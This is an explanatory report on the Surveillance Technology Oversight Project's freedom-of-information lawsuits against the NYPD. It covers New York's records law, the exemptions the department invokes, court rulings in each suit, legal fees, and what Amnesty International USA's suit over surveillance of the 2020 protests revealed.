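# S.T.O.P.'s freedom-of-information lawsuits against the NYPD over surveillance records

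## What are these lawsuits, and how does New York's records law work?

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) is a New York nonprofit that litigates and campaigns against government surveillance. Since December 2019, its lawyers have brought at least seven lawsuits to obtain records from the New York City Police Department (NYPD), five in the group's own name and two for other organizations. The subjects include facial recognition (software that compares a face in an image with a database of photographs to suggest who the person is), the monitoring of protests, and tools that copy the contents of a phone. All seven rely on the state's Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), sections 84 to 90 of the Public Officers Law, which presumes that state and local government records are open to the public.

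Albert Fox Cahn started S.T.O.P. in 2019, as the group told EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization. Michelle Dahl, a civil rights attorney, took over as executive director in October 2025. Cahn remains a board member and "founder-in-residence," according to Dahl (2025), in *Introducing our new Executive Director!*

Luckman (2020), then an organizer at S.T.O.P., argued in a January newsletter, *When The Government Breaks The Law, We Sue*, that the group's suits would reveal important facts about invasive tools and show agencies that they cannot ignore the records law with impunity. Luckman mentioned a suit already under way, *Upturn v. NYPD*, filed on December 23, 2019, over mobile device forensic tools, which decrypt and download what is on a phone. Upturn, a Washington nonprofit, had sent police agencies across the country more than 100 requests for records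 on these tools, and the Manhattan District Attorney's office was among those that complied (S.T.O.P., 2020). S.T.O.P. represented Upturn in the suit, as Koepke, Weil and colleagues (2019) confirm in Upturn's own account, *Upturn, Inc. v. New York City Police Department*. S.T.O.P. filed its first records suit against the NYPD in its own name in July 2020.

A separate city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act (POST Act) of 2020, requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology it uses, even if no one requests it. Each policy must cover how the department uses the technology, the safeguards against abuse and the oversight. These policies provide less information than the contracts, emails and test results that someone can obtain through a FOIL request.

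### From request to lawsuit

On November 23, 2020, for example, S.T.O.P. asked the NYPD for "any and all records" since January 2005 on the accuracy and bias of its facial recognition. FOIL gives an agency five business days to release the records, deny the request in writing, or acknowledge it and estimate when a decision will come. The NYPD acknowledged the request two days later. On January 29, 2021, its records access officer, who makes the first decision on requests, closed it because the department could not locate any matching records.

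Section 89(4) of the law then gives the requester 30 days to appeal within the agency. S.T.O.P. appealed on February 26. The appeals officer, who has ten business days to hand over the records or fully explain the refusal in writing, denied the appeal on March 10. The group's remaining option was to sue. New Yorkers challenge agency decisions through an Article 78 proceeding, named after a part of the state's civil procedure code, and must start it within four months of the final refusal. S.T.O.P. filed on July 8, two days before the deadline, according to the chronology in *Surveillance Tech. Oversight Project v New York City Police Dept* (Edmead, 2021).

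Agencies can also stall. The estimated date for a decision must be "reasonable under the circumstances of the request" (Justia, *2015 New York Laws*, 2015), but nothing stops an agency from missing the date and setting another. FOIL lets the requester appeal a constructive denial, which is a delay or silence that the law treats as a refusal. S.T.O.P. tried this in 2022 with a request about the Gun Recidivist Investigation Program (GRIP) list, which the NYPD uses to track people involved in shootings or gun offenses. According to *Matter of Surveillance Tech. Oversight Project v New York City Police* (Ally, 2025), the NYPD estimated a decision by September 30, warned that the pandemic might delay it by up to a year, and then moved the date to the following February. When S.T.O.P. appealed in November, the department rejected the appeal as premature. One day later it released two documents,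 withheld the rest and closed the request, which forced S.T.O.P. to file a second appeal before it could sue.

In *Matter of Abdur-Rashid v New York City Police Dept*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2018) wrote for the state's highest court that an agency must ultimately release the requested records, certify that it could not find them after a diligent search, or deny the request under one or more exemptions. Under *Rattley v. NYPD* (2001), an agency certifying that it found no records need not describe its search in detail or provide a statement from the person who searched. But a requester who can show a factual basis for believing that the records exist is entitled to a hearing on the point. An agency can also change its answer. The NYPD first told Upturn that it could locate no records, then said after an appeal that it had records but they were exempt, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Upturn, Inc. -against-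 New York City Police Department* (2020).

In court, the agency must prove that an exemption applies. The judge can read disputed records in private, supervise redactions and order disclosure. Since a 2017 amendment, the court must also award reasonable attorney's fees to a requester who "substantially prevailed" if the agency had no reasonable basis for its refusal. Ally explains that a requester can substantially prevail even if the agency voluntarily releases the records after the suit begins but before judgment.

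### The presumption of openness and its exceptions

New York's courts read FOIL in favor of disclosure. In *Fink v. Lefkowitz* (1979), the Court of Appeals wrote that official secrecy is "anathematic to our form of government" and held that an agency may withhold a record only if it falls squarely within one of the statute's exemptions. *Gould v. New York City Police Dept* (Ciparick, 1996) dealt with how an agency must show that an exemption applies. The petitioners wanted police documents about their own arrests. The court refused to exempt all the follow-up reports that officers write on complaints as internal material, but it left the NYPD free to claim an exemption for particular records. It required a "particularized and specific justification" for each refusal, and the legislature has since written that requirement into section 87(2), which lists the exemptions.

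The NYPD leans on four of them in surveillance cases:

- Non-routine investigative techniques, section 87(2)(e)(iv). The rationale goes back to *Fink*, where the court said that FOIL was not meant "to furnish the safecracker with the combination to the safe."
- Interference with investigations or judicial proceedings, section 87(2)(e)(i).
- Internal deliberations, section 87(2)(g), which covers material passing within or between agencies that is not final policy or a final determination.
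- Personal privacy, section 87(2)(b).

The NYPD cited the first three exemptions in its January 2021 email refusing Amnesty International USA's request for records on surveillance technology (Love, 2022, *Amnesty Intl. USA v New York City Police Dept*). For the GRIP list, it cited privacy and another exemption for disclosures that could endanger someone's life or safety.

*Gould* binds the police more tightly in some situations than in others. In *Lesher v. Hynes* (2012), the Court of Appeals let a prosecutor with a pending case describe the generic kinds of documents withheld and the generic risks of releasing them, without showing a particular harm for each document. Once an exemption applies to a record, DiFiore wrote, a court cannot order its release on some other ground of public policy, so a judge cannot weigh the public's interest against the exemption. Disputes under FOIL are therefore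 about whether an exemption fits the record and how much of the record it covers, since the agency must release whatever it can separate from the exempt part.

### Broad requests and the burden argument

The NYPD also refuses requests without relying on any exemption, by arguing that answering would take too much work. Section 89(3), which governs this argument, requires the requester to have "reasonably described" the records so that staff can find them. The NYPD has read that requirement strictly. When S.T.O.P. asked about facial recognition around Times Square, the department replied that "facial recognition" was too ambiguous to allow a response, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, Inc. -against- New York City Police Department* (2020).

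Section 89(3) also bars an agency from refusing a request because it is voluminous, or because the agency lacks the staff to find and review the records, if the agency could hire an outside service to do the work. The agency can recover the cost of that service. The Court of Appeals had already held in *Konigsberg v. Coughlin* (1986) that an agency cannot avoid disclosure on the "naked allegation" that it would have to review thousands of documents. For electronic records, the test is whether the agency can retrieve them with reasonable effort.

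The NYPD still has some grounds for refusing requests. The rule on volume depends on whether an outside service could do the work, and the department has argued in the Amnesty case that privacy concerns prevent it from giving its files to a contractor. An appeals court also found that the NYPD had a reasonable basis for refusing a request by the *Jewish Press*, a newspaper, because the request didn't define a time period. Volume remains a common defense. The department identified more than 100,000 records on its "Sentiment Meter," a product of the company Elucd that tracks block by block what New Yorkers think of the police, and then refused S.T.O.P.'s request as "unduly burdensome," according to S.T.O.P.'s page on that suit (2020).

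### Refusing to confirm or deny

In *Abdur-Rashid v. NYPD* (2018), the Court of Appeals allowed the police a stronger form of secrecy, refusing to say whether they had the requested records at all. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA once refused to confirm or deny having records about. Talib Abdur-Rashid, who led a mosque, and Samir Hashmi, who belonged to a university student group, had made separate requests after news reports described a police program aimed at Muslims. Each asked for any NYPD records of surveillance or investigation of himself and his organization over the previous six years.

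The department's evidence was a 22-page affidavit from its chief of intelligence, Thomas Galati. He argued that either answer would reveal whether the police had an interest in a given person, and that many such answers together would map the department's counterterrorism work. The court agreed and added that the NYPD had to be free to give the same reply to people it was not investigating, because otherwise the reply would identify the targets.

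DiFiore called this "the rare case." Her opinion covers requests about whether the police are investigating a specific person or organization. It requires the agency to make a factual showing each time, and it leaves open whether an agency may answer this way in other situations. Judge Wilson, who dissented in part, doubted that the ruling would stay that narrow. He wrote that, by the majority's logic, a police agency should give the same non-answer to every request about investigations. He would have required agencies to try each less secretive response first: redacting a document, then listing what they withhold, then admitting only that something exists.

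An early ruling suggested that the limit had some effect. In January 2019 a trial judge ordered the NYPD to respond to a request about interference with protesters' cell phones, according to a New York Civil Liberties Union statement reposted by Dissent (2019), in *Court Rejects Secrecy Loophole, Rules NYPD Must Respond To Records Request*. S.T.O.P.'s suits differ even more from *Abdur-Rashid* because they all seek records about how the NYPD's tools and programs work, rather than about whether the department is watching a named person.

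### Which court decides

In New York the Supreme Court is a trial court. Appeals from Manhattan go to the First Department of the Appellate Division, and from there to the Court of Appeals, the highest court in the state. A trial judge's ruling decides the case at hand but does not bind other judges. *Abdur-Rashid* began with two conflicting rulings in 2014. One Manhattan judge accepted the NYPD's refusal to confirm or deny and dismissed Abdur-Rashid's case, while another held that FOIL did not permit the same refusal and let Hashmi's go forward. The appeals courts later resolved the disagreement. S.T.O.P. can therefore win the records in one case before a trial judge, and the NYPD can still raise the same argument before the next one.

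### The suits

The table lists the seven records suits. Six are on S.T.O.P.'s website, and the other, the GRIP case, appears in court records. There may be an eighth, because S.T.O.P.'s *2023 Annual Report* counts three records suits against the NYPD that year without naming them, and only two have an identifiable docket. One of those two, which S.T.O.P. (2023) announced in March, challenges the NYPD's handling of FOIL as a whole, alleging delays in 42,000 responses over four years. The table leaves out S.T.O.P.'s October 2025 federal suit over the NYPD's Domain Awareness System, a network that pools surveillance data, because that suit is about the surveillance itself, not access to records.

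| Subject | Year filed | Outside law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-search tools (for Upturn) | 2019 | Shearman & Sterling |
| Facial recognition in Times Square | 2020 | Shearman & Sterling |
| Sentiment Meter | 2020 | Debevoise & Plimpton |
| Accuracy and bias of facial recognition | 2021 | Weil, Gotshal & Manges |
| Surveillance of the 2020 protests (for Amnesty International USA) | 2021 | Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan |
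| Systematic FOIL delays | 2023 | Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan |
| GRIP list | 2023 | Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan |

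## How have courts treated the NYPD's reasons for withholding surveillance records?

Trial judges have mostly rejected the NYPD's reasons when they have ruled on them. In the suits over the Sentiment Meter and the GRIP list, they found that the large number of records did not excuse refusing almost the entire request. In the suit over the accuracy of facial recognition, a judge doubted the NYPD's statement that it had found no records and ordered a hearing. But three of the five suits discussed here have no published final outcome, and the NYPD has won other cases by giving a more specific reason for secrecy.

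### Times Square: "facial recognition" as an ambiguous term

S.T.O.P. made its Times Square request on October 8, 2019, after a tip that the NYPD was using undisclosed biometric surveillance there. The group asked for contracts, policies and agreements with other agencies, according to the Daily Dot. The NYPD refused the request as too ambiguous, then rejected the group's appeal in less than a day.

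The NYPD's claim that the term "facial recognition" is ambiguous is hard to believe. As S.T.O.P. points out, the department had already released information about other facial recognition programs. By March 2020, its Patrol Guide, the manual for officers, also had a section on "Facial Recognition Technology." In its next request on the subject, S.T.O.P. nevertheless defined the term as software that can identify a person from a still image or a video.

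S.T.O.P. sued in July 2020 (index number 155486/2020), and the NYPD moved to dismiss the case that October. The group still describes the litigation as ongoing. No ruling appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether a judge has considered the ambiguity argument.

### The Sentiment Meter: too many records

On November 26, 2019, S.T.O.P. asked the NYPD for its contracts, reports and communications with Elucd since January 2016, and any instructions for using the company's products. The group alleged that the department had spent at least $3 million on the Sentiment Meter and that Elucd had collected data from more than 250,000 New Yorkers. The NYPD had cited an overall trust rating from the tool but had not released results for precincts or neighborhoods. VentureBeat's *New York Police Department sued over sentiment data tracking tool* reports that the department said it had no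 access to the raw data, such as respondents' race and location.

The NYPD first refused the request without giving any numbers. When S.T.O.P. appealed, the NYPD replied the next day that it had found 122,540 emails with Elucd and 159,104 communications about the use of Elucd products, but no contracts from the period. S.T.O.P. sued on October 1, 2020 (index number 158227/2020; S.T.O.P., 2020). The NYPD moved to dismiss, and the court did not rule on the motion for more than three years.

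On June 26, 2024, Justice Arlene Bluth of the New York Supreme Court refused to dismiss *Surveillance Tech. Oversight Project, Inc. v New York City Police Dept*, but did not yet order the NYPD to release anything. Bluth, who had only recently received the case, apologized on behalf of the court system for the "inexcusable and lengthy delay." She wanted to know more about how the department reviews documents, since lawyers have software that can sort large collections quickly. She also suggested that the NYPD could release the records in batches or agree with S.T.O.P. on a smaller set. She wrote that she had no interest in ordering the task if the department could show it was impossible.

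The NYPD gave a new count of at least 161,214 pages and argued that it could not let an outside company review them because they were sensitive and some might concern victims of sex offenses. Bluth granted S.T.O.P.'s petition on September 16, in a second New York Supreme Court ruling of the same name (2024). She explained that the legislature had added the rule on volume in 2008 to stop agencies from using the size of a request or a lack of staff as an excuse. She noted that the NYPD's lawyer had given no examples of sensitive material, and that S.T.O.P. was asking for correspondence with an outside company about a public opinion tool, not victims' files. The department could redact any personal details it found, she said.

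Bluth gave the NYPD until January 31, 2025, to produce the records, more than five years after the request, and allowed it to seek an extension. She also awarded S.T.O.P. its legal fees but left the amount to a later motion, on which there appears to be no published ruling.

The NYPD can still argue that other requests are impossible to fulfill, because she found only that this number of pages, though large, fell short of a "wholly impossible task." In the Amnesty case, the NYPD claimed at one point that 30 million documents were involved, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD to produce biometric monitoring of protesters*.

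### Accuracy and bias: no records found

Manhattan's appeals court treats a records request as moot once the agency certifies under *Rattley* that a diligent search found nothing.

A requester can challenge the certification at a hearing under *Gould*, but needs more than suspicion to get one. In November 2025, the New York Appellate Division applied the rules on certifications and hearings in *Matter of Madrid v. Mazur* and found that the requester had offered no factual basis for believing that the missing records existed.

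S.T.O.P. did have such a basis in its suit over facial recognition (index number 156442/2021). Edmead rejected the group's claim that the NYPD had failed to certify its search. But S.T.O.P. had also found three NYPD documents on facial recognition: a question-and-answer web page, the Patrol Guide section, and an impact and use policy from April 2021. The NYPD referred in them to other material it had reviewed while writing its rules. S.T.O.P. argued that a department with protocols against misidentification and bias must have documents about those protocols.

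The NYPD responded that the web page and the Patrol Guide were already public, that the policy fell outside the request, and that other people had written the source material. Edmead rejected all these arguments. She wrote that the department had hinted at exemptions without naming one, and that S.T.O.P.'s request was so broad that the three documents made it impossible to believe the NYPD's claim that it had found nothing. Of the three, the policy matches the request least well because it dates from five months after the period S.T.O.P. asked about, although the NYPD may have gathered the material behind it earlier.

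On December 28, 2021, Edmead sent the dispute to a special referee, a court officer who would hear evidence and decide whether more records existed. If they did, the NYPD would have to release them or show that an exemption applied. She held that it was too early to award legal fees because S.T.O.P. had won only a hearing. Her order is the last filing S.T.O.P. lists. There appears to be no published result from the hearing, nor any public confirmation that it took place.

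Documents from the Amnesty suit have since raised further doubts about the NYPD's search. In November 2025, Amnesty International USA reported that, according to those documents, the department stopped tracking the accuracy of facial recognition in 2015 after finding the error rate too high. S.T.O.P.'s request covered 2005 to 2020, so any surviving records of that tracking should have fallen within its scope.

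### The GRIP list: exemptions for almost everything

S.T.O.P. sued over the GRIP list on April 13, 2023 (index number 153402/2023). The two sides discussed narrowing the search, but the talks ended, and in October the NYPD moved to dismiss. It still released records, and in February 2024 the parties signed a partial settlement stating that the NYPD had satisfied the request. They could not agree on legal fees, so Ally had to decide whether it had been reasonable for the NYPD to withhold the records.

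The department told Ally that it had believed S.T.O.P. wanted the list itself, which contains detailed information about individuals, and that releasing it could have invaded their privacy or endangered them. Ally noted that the request asked for all records relating to the list, including memoranda, analyses and correspondence. Privacy, safety and internal deliberations might have justified redactions, he wrote, but not withholding the documents entirely. An agency may withhold a whole category of records if releasing them would interfere with investigations, but the NYPD had not proved that releasing everything S.T.O.P. requested would do so.

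The NYPD also argued that its keyword searches had returned 165,617 emails and attachments. Ally rejected this argument for reasons close to Bluth's: the department had not shown that it lacked staff or could not hire outside help, it kept the records in identifiable electronic databases, and the request covered less than 17 months. He also took the eventual release as a sign that the work had been manageable, which is less convincing because an agency may release far fewer documents than its first search returned.

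### School metal detectors: withholding upheld

The NYPD did better against the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which asked on January 3, 2020, for records about metal detectors in public schools. The department has had to produce data on its metal detector program since 2016, according to NYCLU's *New York Civil Liberties Union v. New York City Police Department*. In April 2021, Edmead, who later ordered the facial recognition hearing, dismissed the case in the New York Supreme Court's *New York Civil Liberties Union vs. New York City Police* (2021).

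The NYCLU appealed and lost. In *Matter of New York Civ. Liberties Union v New York City Police* (2022), the New York Appellate Division unanimously allowed the NYPD to withhold which schools used metal detectors, which schools had asked to remove them, how many safety agents each school had, and what types of weapons officers had seized. The department had already disclosed some of this information, but the judges accepted that releasing comprehensive figures would weaken the deterrent effect of keeping it confidential. Presumably, someone planning to bring a weapon to school could use the records to find out which schools don't scan for weapons.

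In this case the NYPD tied a particular harm to particular facts, whereas in the GRIP case it restated the exemptions and applied them to nearly everything. The NYCLU ruling might help the department withhold the locations of cameras or sensors. It would be less useful against a request for contracts or error rates, which would not reveal where the police are watching. Because the ruling comes from an appeals court, it carries more weight than the trial rulings in S.T.O.P.'s favor. But in its *LAS v NYPD Decision* (2025), the same court, the New York Appellate Division, agreed that the department had not justified withholding records of its surveillance purchases.

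### Attorney's fees

Before the 2017 amendment, a judge could deny legal fees even to a requester who had substantially prevailed against an unreasonable refusal. Judges must now award fees in such cases, though an agency can still avoid paying if its argument was wrong but reasonable. The NYCLU received no fees because it had not substantially prevailed.

The NYPD did not dispute that S.T.O.P. had substantially prevailed in the GRIP case, but argued that its refusal had been reasonable and that the amount requested was too high. S.T.O.P. calculated its fees and costs at $62,959.38 but voluntarily reduced its request to $41,324.86. The NYPD said it should owe no more than $12,273.97. In April 2025 Ally awarded the full $41,324.86. He included time that S.T.O.P.'s lawyers had spent on the request and internal appeals before suing, because the NYPD's failure to comply had made the litigation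 necessary. S.T.O.P. could recover fees for the work of its outside firm, Quinn Emanuel, even though the firm had represented it for free.

Seven weeks later, the New York Appellate Division was less generous in another S.T.O.P. records suit that had also ended in a partial settlement. In *Matter of Surveillance Tech. Oversight Project v New York City Police Dept* (2025), it cut the group's legal-fee award from $76,424.32 to $34,999.80. The judges found that Quinn Emanuel's team had claimed two to three times the typical rate for lawyers experienced in FOIL cases, although the team's expertise was in other areas. They did not change the hourly rates of S.T.O.P.'s own lawyers but reduced the number of hours counted. The decision did not affect Ally's award, but it gives the NYPD a strong argument against similar bills from large firms.

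The suit appears to be index number 151747/2023, which Ally also cites. It would bring S.T.O.P.'s known records suits against the NYPD to eight and account for the third of the three the group counted in 2023.

### Delay as a refusal

S.T.O.P.'s broadest suit (index number 152641/2023) concerns 42,000 requests that the NYPD allegedly delayed. S.T.O.P. (2023) alleged that the extensions the NYPD claimed added up to more than 34 years in 2019 and more than 50 years by 2021. The group wanted the court to appoint a monitor.

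The suit also concerned ten of S.T.O.P.'s own requests. S.T.O.P. filed four on November 2, 2022, about tools for searching personal data and analyzing social networks. It filed five more on December 22, about subjects including facial recognition spending, product trials and emails with the company Clearview AI. The last, in January 2023, was about police recording people at a Drake concert at the Apollo Theater.

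In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Cross-Motion to Dismiss and Exhibits* (2023), filed that July, the NYPD argued that S.T.O.P. had sued too early because the department had not yet decided any of the ten requests. It had acknowledged each one on time and estimated that an answer would take about 90 business days. S.T.O.P. appealed the November requests after 12 business days, the concert request after 13 and the December requests after 34, then sued before any of the estimated dates arrived. In the NYPD's view, a delay could become a constructive denial only if the department failed to answer within a reasonable time after its estimated date.

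The department also described a backlog in which at least 7,153 open requests from 2022 were ahead of S.T.O.P.'s November requests and at least 8,316 were ahead of its December requests. The FOIL unit had eleven investigators in May 2023, but two were on leave and two had joined only in April. S.T.O.P.'s requests were also more complicated than a request for a single police report, because investigators had to contact every unit likely to use a technology, ask a separate unit to search emails, and review the results for exemptions.

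Earlier rulings support part of this defense. FOIL sets no deadline for a final decision, and in a 2013 case brought by *The New York Times*, the Appellate Division declined to find that the NYPD had a practice of responding late. In 2018 the court reversed a trial judge who had treated another city agency's repeated extensions as a constructive denial. The State Assembly has passed the FOIL Timeline Act, which would set strict deadlines, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Thanksgiving Newsletter 2025* (2025). The bill would also need the approval of the Senate and the governor.

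The NYPD handled the November requests in a less orderly way than it suggested in its argument. It had estimated a decision by March 24, 2023, but did not extend that date until April 10. It then moved the estimates for all ten requests to August 2.

To show that it was not obstructing requesters, the department cited S.T.O.P.'s own statistics, by which it had closed 86% of the requests it received from 2019 through 2022. Its own counts were slightly lower but gave similar percentages:

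| Year of request | Requests received | Still open | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23,367 | 687 | 2.9% |
| 2020 | 19,020 | 1,792 | 9.4% |
| 2021 | 19,175 | 3,045 | 15.9% |
| 2022 | 24,059 | 5,672 | 23.6% |

The NYPD had less time to answer the newer requests, so the rising share does not prove that it was getting slower. The 2019 figure is more troubling because those 687 people had waited more than three years. The department counts denied requests as closed, so the 86% does not measure how often the public received records.

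S.T.O.P. and Quinn Emanuel held a press conference outside the courthouse before a hearing on November 8, 2023, and S.T.O.P. said that a win would overhaul how the NYPD responds to requests. There appears to be no published ruling from that hearing. S.T.O.P. later wrote in its annual report that all three of its 2023 records suits had uncovered documents, but it reported no court order changing the department's practices.

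A similar case suggests why such an order would be hard to win. Steven Lee asked the NYPD for records in July 2021, and the department extended its deadline to June 24, 2022, a date it had also given for 4,660 other requests. Lee appealed almost seven months after that date, and the NYPD told him his appeal was too early. He sued on behalf of himself and the other requesters who were still waiting.

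In *Lee v City of New York* (2024), Justice Judy Kim of the New York Supreme Court refused to let Lee represent other requesters. She reasoned that a ruling on the NYPD's procedures in one person's case would protect everyone in the same position, and that nobody had shown that the department had defied earlier court orders. But she wrote that a requester can sue once the NYPD denies an appeal over a delay, "presumably" even if the department calls the appeal premature. Her reasoning weakens the NYPD's main defense against S.T.O.P., although Lee, unlike S.T.O.P., had waited for his response date to pass. Kim let Lee's individual claim proceed and ordered the NYPD to answer it by January 24, 2025.

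## What did the lawsuit over the 2020 protests obtain, and whom did S.T.O.P. represent?

S.T.O.P. brought this suit for Amnesty International USA, the American subsidiary of the London-based human rights organization. The two groups eventually obtained more than 2,700 NYPD documents. Most of the examples they have published concern facial recognition, and only two clearly involve 2020 protesters. There is no evidence that S.T.O.P. represented any individual protester.

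### The request

Protests spread across the country after the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis on May 25, 2020. Journalists and civil society groups reported that the NYPD was tracking demonstrators in New York with drones, video analytics and license plate readers. Amnesty International USA's *Verified Petition*, which opened the lawsuit, says Amnesty wanted to know what other surveillance tools the department had.

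Its request of September 15, 2020, had seven parts. Five covered the NYPD's purchases between March 1 and September 1 of that year:

- facial recognition
- drones
- gait recognition, which tries to identify people by how they walk
- cell-site simulators, which can track nearby phones
- devices that record ambient sound

For facial and gait recognition, Amnesty also requested any guidance on which images officers submitted, where the images came from, why officers ran individual searches and what they did with the results. In the sixth part of its request, it asked for all correspondence about buying electronic surveillance tools, without specifying a date range. In the last part, it asked for a list of everything the New York Police Foundation had donated to the department since January 2010.

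None of the request's seven parts mentions protests. Amnesty relied instead on the date range, which began shortly before the demonstrations and continued through them. The request was therefore likely to bring in many records about surveillance technology that were unrelated to protesters.

### The NYPD's changing reasons

The NYPD refused the whole request on January 29, 2021. It cited exemptions for investigative techniques, interference with investigations, internal deliberations and confidential sources, but did not explain which exemption applied to which part of the request. Amnesty appealed on March 1, objecting that the department had merely recited the statute and citing the disclosures that the POST Act already required.

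Sergeant Jordan Mazur, the appeals officer, rejected the appeal two weeks later. He wrote that a request for "all documents" did not reasonably describe any records and that finding them would take extraordinary effort. He added that some records, if they existed, might reveal trade secrets or harm contract negotiations. Love later observed that Mazur had entirely abandoned the department's original reasoning.

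Mazur also argued that the NYPD could not find records about acquiring and managing a technology just by searching for a keyword such as "Clearview AI," the name of a facial recognition company. Amnesty later learned that on March 2 the department had sent another requester its correspondence with Clearview. That release weakened his argument, although emails with one company are easier to find than every record about buying and overseeing its product.

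S.T.O.P. and Quinn Emanuel filed suit on July 15, 2021, four months after Mazur's letter. They asked the court to order the records released or, failing that, to examine them privately. They also asked for legal fees.

### One contract amendment and a list of donations

The NYPD produced its first records on March 4, 2022, the day its response to the suit was due. It released records of donations from the police foundation and an amendment to its contract with Flymotion LLC, a drone company. The amendment's title, "First Amendment Agreement," refers to a first change to the contract, not to free speech. The department said a diligent search had found no other documents on the five technologies.

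The NYPD then asked Love to dismiss the case. It argued that this release had settled most of the dispute and that the rest of the request was too burdensome. It also argued that Amnesty's petition contained no factual basis for doubting the search. Love called this last argument "incomprehensible," because Amnesty had filed the petition almost eight months before the NYPD produced anything. He added that the department seemed to have deliberately misread the request as one for purchase contracts alone, when Amnesty had also asked how officers used the technologies.

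### From 30 million emails to 2,700 documents

The NYPD based its claim about the burden on an email search by its lawyer. The lawyer searched for terms such as "drone" and "facial recognition technology" and for the names of about 82 companies that had contracts with the department, "possibly" for the kinds of technology Amnesty had listed. The search returned more than 30 million emails.

That number reflects how the department searched more than how many relevant records exist. A company's name can appear in emails about invoices, marketing or unrelated products, and Amnesty had named only 23 companies. Still, Amnesty had asked for all correspondence about buying surveillance tools, with no date limits, which gave the department some reason to search widely.

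After the suit began, lawyers for the two sides met repeatedly and cut the documents the NYPD would have to review to about 2,700, or roughly one for every 11,000 emails in the original search. Love's ruling does not list the search terms or dates they agreed on.

Love wrote that this reduction "utterly refuted" the NYPD's claim that the original request was too voluminous. In their op-ed about the case, Cahn and the Amnesty researcher Mahmoudi instead treated his words as a rejection of the claim that 2,700 documents would take too long to review. Love did not decide whether the NYPD could have refused to review 30 million emails if the negotiations had failed, so the ruling offers little help to a requester who cannot agree with an agency on a smaller number.

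### What the judge ordered

Love granted Amnesty's petition in part on July 29, 2022. He told Amnesty to submit a new request for the roughly 2,700 documents. The NYPD then had to release them, with any necessary redactions, or explain specifically how each withheld document fell under an exemption. Love could not decide which documents were exempt because neither side had given him the list. If the new request led to another lawsuit, he wanted that case sent back to him. His order did not mention legal fees.

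Many accounts made the ruling sound more decisive than it was. Amnesty International UK's *USA* said the court had ordered the NYPD to disclose the documents, and the Bronx Times headline *NYPD must hand over 2,700 surveillance docs on 2020 BLM protests* suggested the same. Amnesty International's 2022 press release *USA* did mention that Amnesty first had to resubmit its request. Biometric Update correctly reported that the NYPD could either release each document or justify withholding it, and that the order set no deadline.

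### More than three years until publication

The NYPD appealed. In October 2022 Cahn and Mahmoudi urged Mayor Eric Adams to stop the appeal and release the records, and called on the City Council to hold hearings on police surveillance. They argued that the department was spending more time fighting the request than it would need to review the documents. The appeal appears to have no published decision, and it is unclear whether the NYPD withdrew it.

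S.T.O.P. wrote in its 2023 annual report that the NYPD "was forced to begin providing records" late that year, but did not explain what forced it. The groups published their findings on November 13, 2025, in a press release from Amnesty International USA (2025). They called the case a five-year lawsuit, but the five years date from Amnesty's request, and the suit began a little over four years before the release.

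The case may not be over. The groups refer to more than 2,700 documents "to date," and S.T.O.P.'s web page *Amnesty International USA -against- New York City Police Department* (2025), updated six days after the announcement, still lists the case as "Filed." The groups have not said how many documents the NYPD redacted or withheld.

### What the groups found

Amnesty International's *USA*, its version of the November 2025 announcement, gives the fullest account of the findings. According to the groups, the records show that by April 17, 2020, the NYPD had spent more than $5 million on facial recognition over 2019 and 2020, and that it was spending at least $100,000 more each year. They do not break down the total by company or contract.

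The announcement also describes seven cases of surveillance:

| Date | What drew police attention, according to the groups | Facial recognition used? | Involved the 2020 protests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | Slang on social media, including a post calling New Year's Eve in Times Square "da BOMB" | Yes | No |
| December 31, 2019 | Two men in Times Square who were not dancing and spoke a Middle Eastern language | Yes | No |
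| February 1, 2020 | Graffiti reading "FTP," short for "fuck the police" | Apparently | No, it came before them |
| April 22, 2020 | Two singers' music video | Yes | No |
| June 3, 2020 | Political speech by a "controversial protestor on twitter" | Not stated | Apparently |
| June 5, 2020 | A Black Lives Matter protester's post that "cops should die" | Yes | Yes |
| Not given | A private Instagram account | Police worked with a facial recognition company | Not stated |

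In the Instagram case, the groups allege that officers violated NYPD policy by working with the US Marshals Service to bring in the company. The groups do not name the company or say whose account it was.

The case of the two men in Times Square is the clearest evidence of profiling because the groups quote the report that led to the search. Its author complained that the men "had no females with them" and made people uneasy, and that one of them had yelled into his phone in a bathroom. The quoted passage doesn't describe a crime, which suggests that police ran a facial recognition search because someone found the men's language and behavior suspicious.

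The social media cases are harder to judge. The groups call the "cops should die" post hyperbole, but an officer could have read it as a threat, especially during a week of tense protests. An officer might have wanted to check a post about Times Square on New Year's Eve that contained the word "bomb", though reading the whole sentence should have settled the matter. Without the full posts and the officers' notes, it is hard to know what else police considered.

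The June 3 case shows more about how the NYPD treated protesters, though the groups do not say that officers used facial recognition. According to the announcement, police acknowledged that there was no threat or urgent danger but decided to keep monitoring the person's social media accounts. The NYPD is subject to the Handschu consent decree, a decades-old court settlement that limits its surveillance of political activity. Cahn and Mahmoudi argue that the settlement has not kept up with digital surveillance. The groups do not claim in their announcement that a court has found a violation in this case.

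Another widely cited finding, which Amnesty and its partners reported in 2022, is that New Yorkers in areas with more police stops were also more exposed to facial recognition. They did that research before the NYPD began releasing the 2,700 documents, so the finding did not come from the lawsuit.

### Why some cases predate the request

Three of the cases happened before March 1, 2020, when the period covered by most of Amnesty's request began. The groups do not explain why these cases were included. The records may have come from the part of the request about correspondence on buying surveillance tools, which had no date limits. For example, officers testing a company's software might have discussed earlier searches with its staff. Emails written between March and September could also have described older cases or attached records of them. Or the two sides may have agreed on a wider period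 when they negotiated the list of 2,700 documents.

The documents would help settle the question. JURIST's *Rights groups claim 2,700 NYPD documents disclosed in lawsuit reveal 'surveillance abuses'* reports that the groups released them, but no public collection of the files appears to exist. The announcement contains only short quotations, so the public has to rely largely on the interpretation of two organizations that were already campaigning to ban facial recognition. Siffert's *Amnesty Newsletter*, a message from S.T.O.P.'s legal director to its supporters, repeats several of the findings and calls for a ban, but adds no documents that would let readers check them.

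### The NYPD's side

The NYPD does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings. Neither the groups' announcement nor JURIST's article includes a comment from the department.

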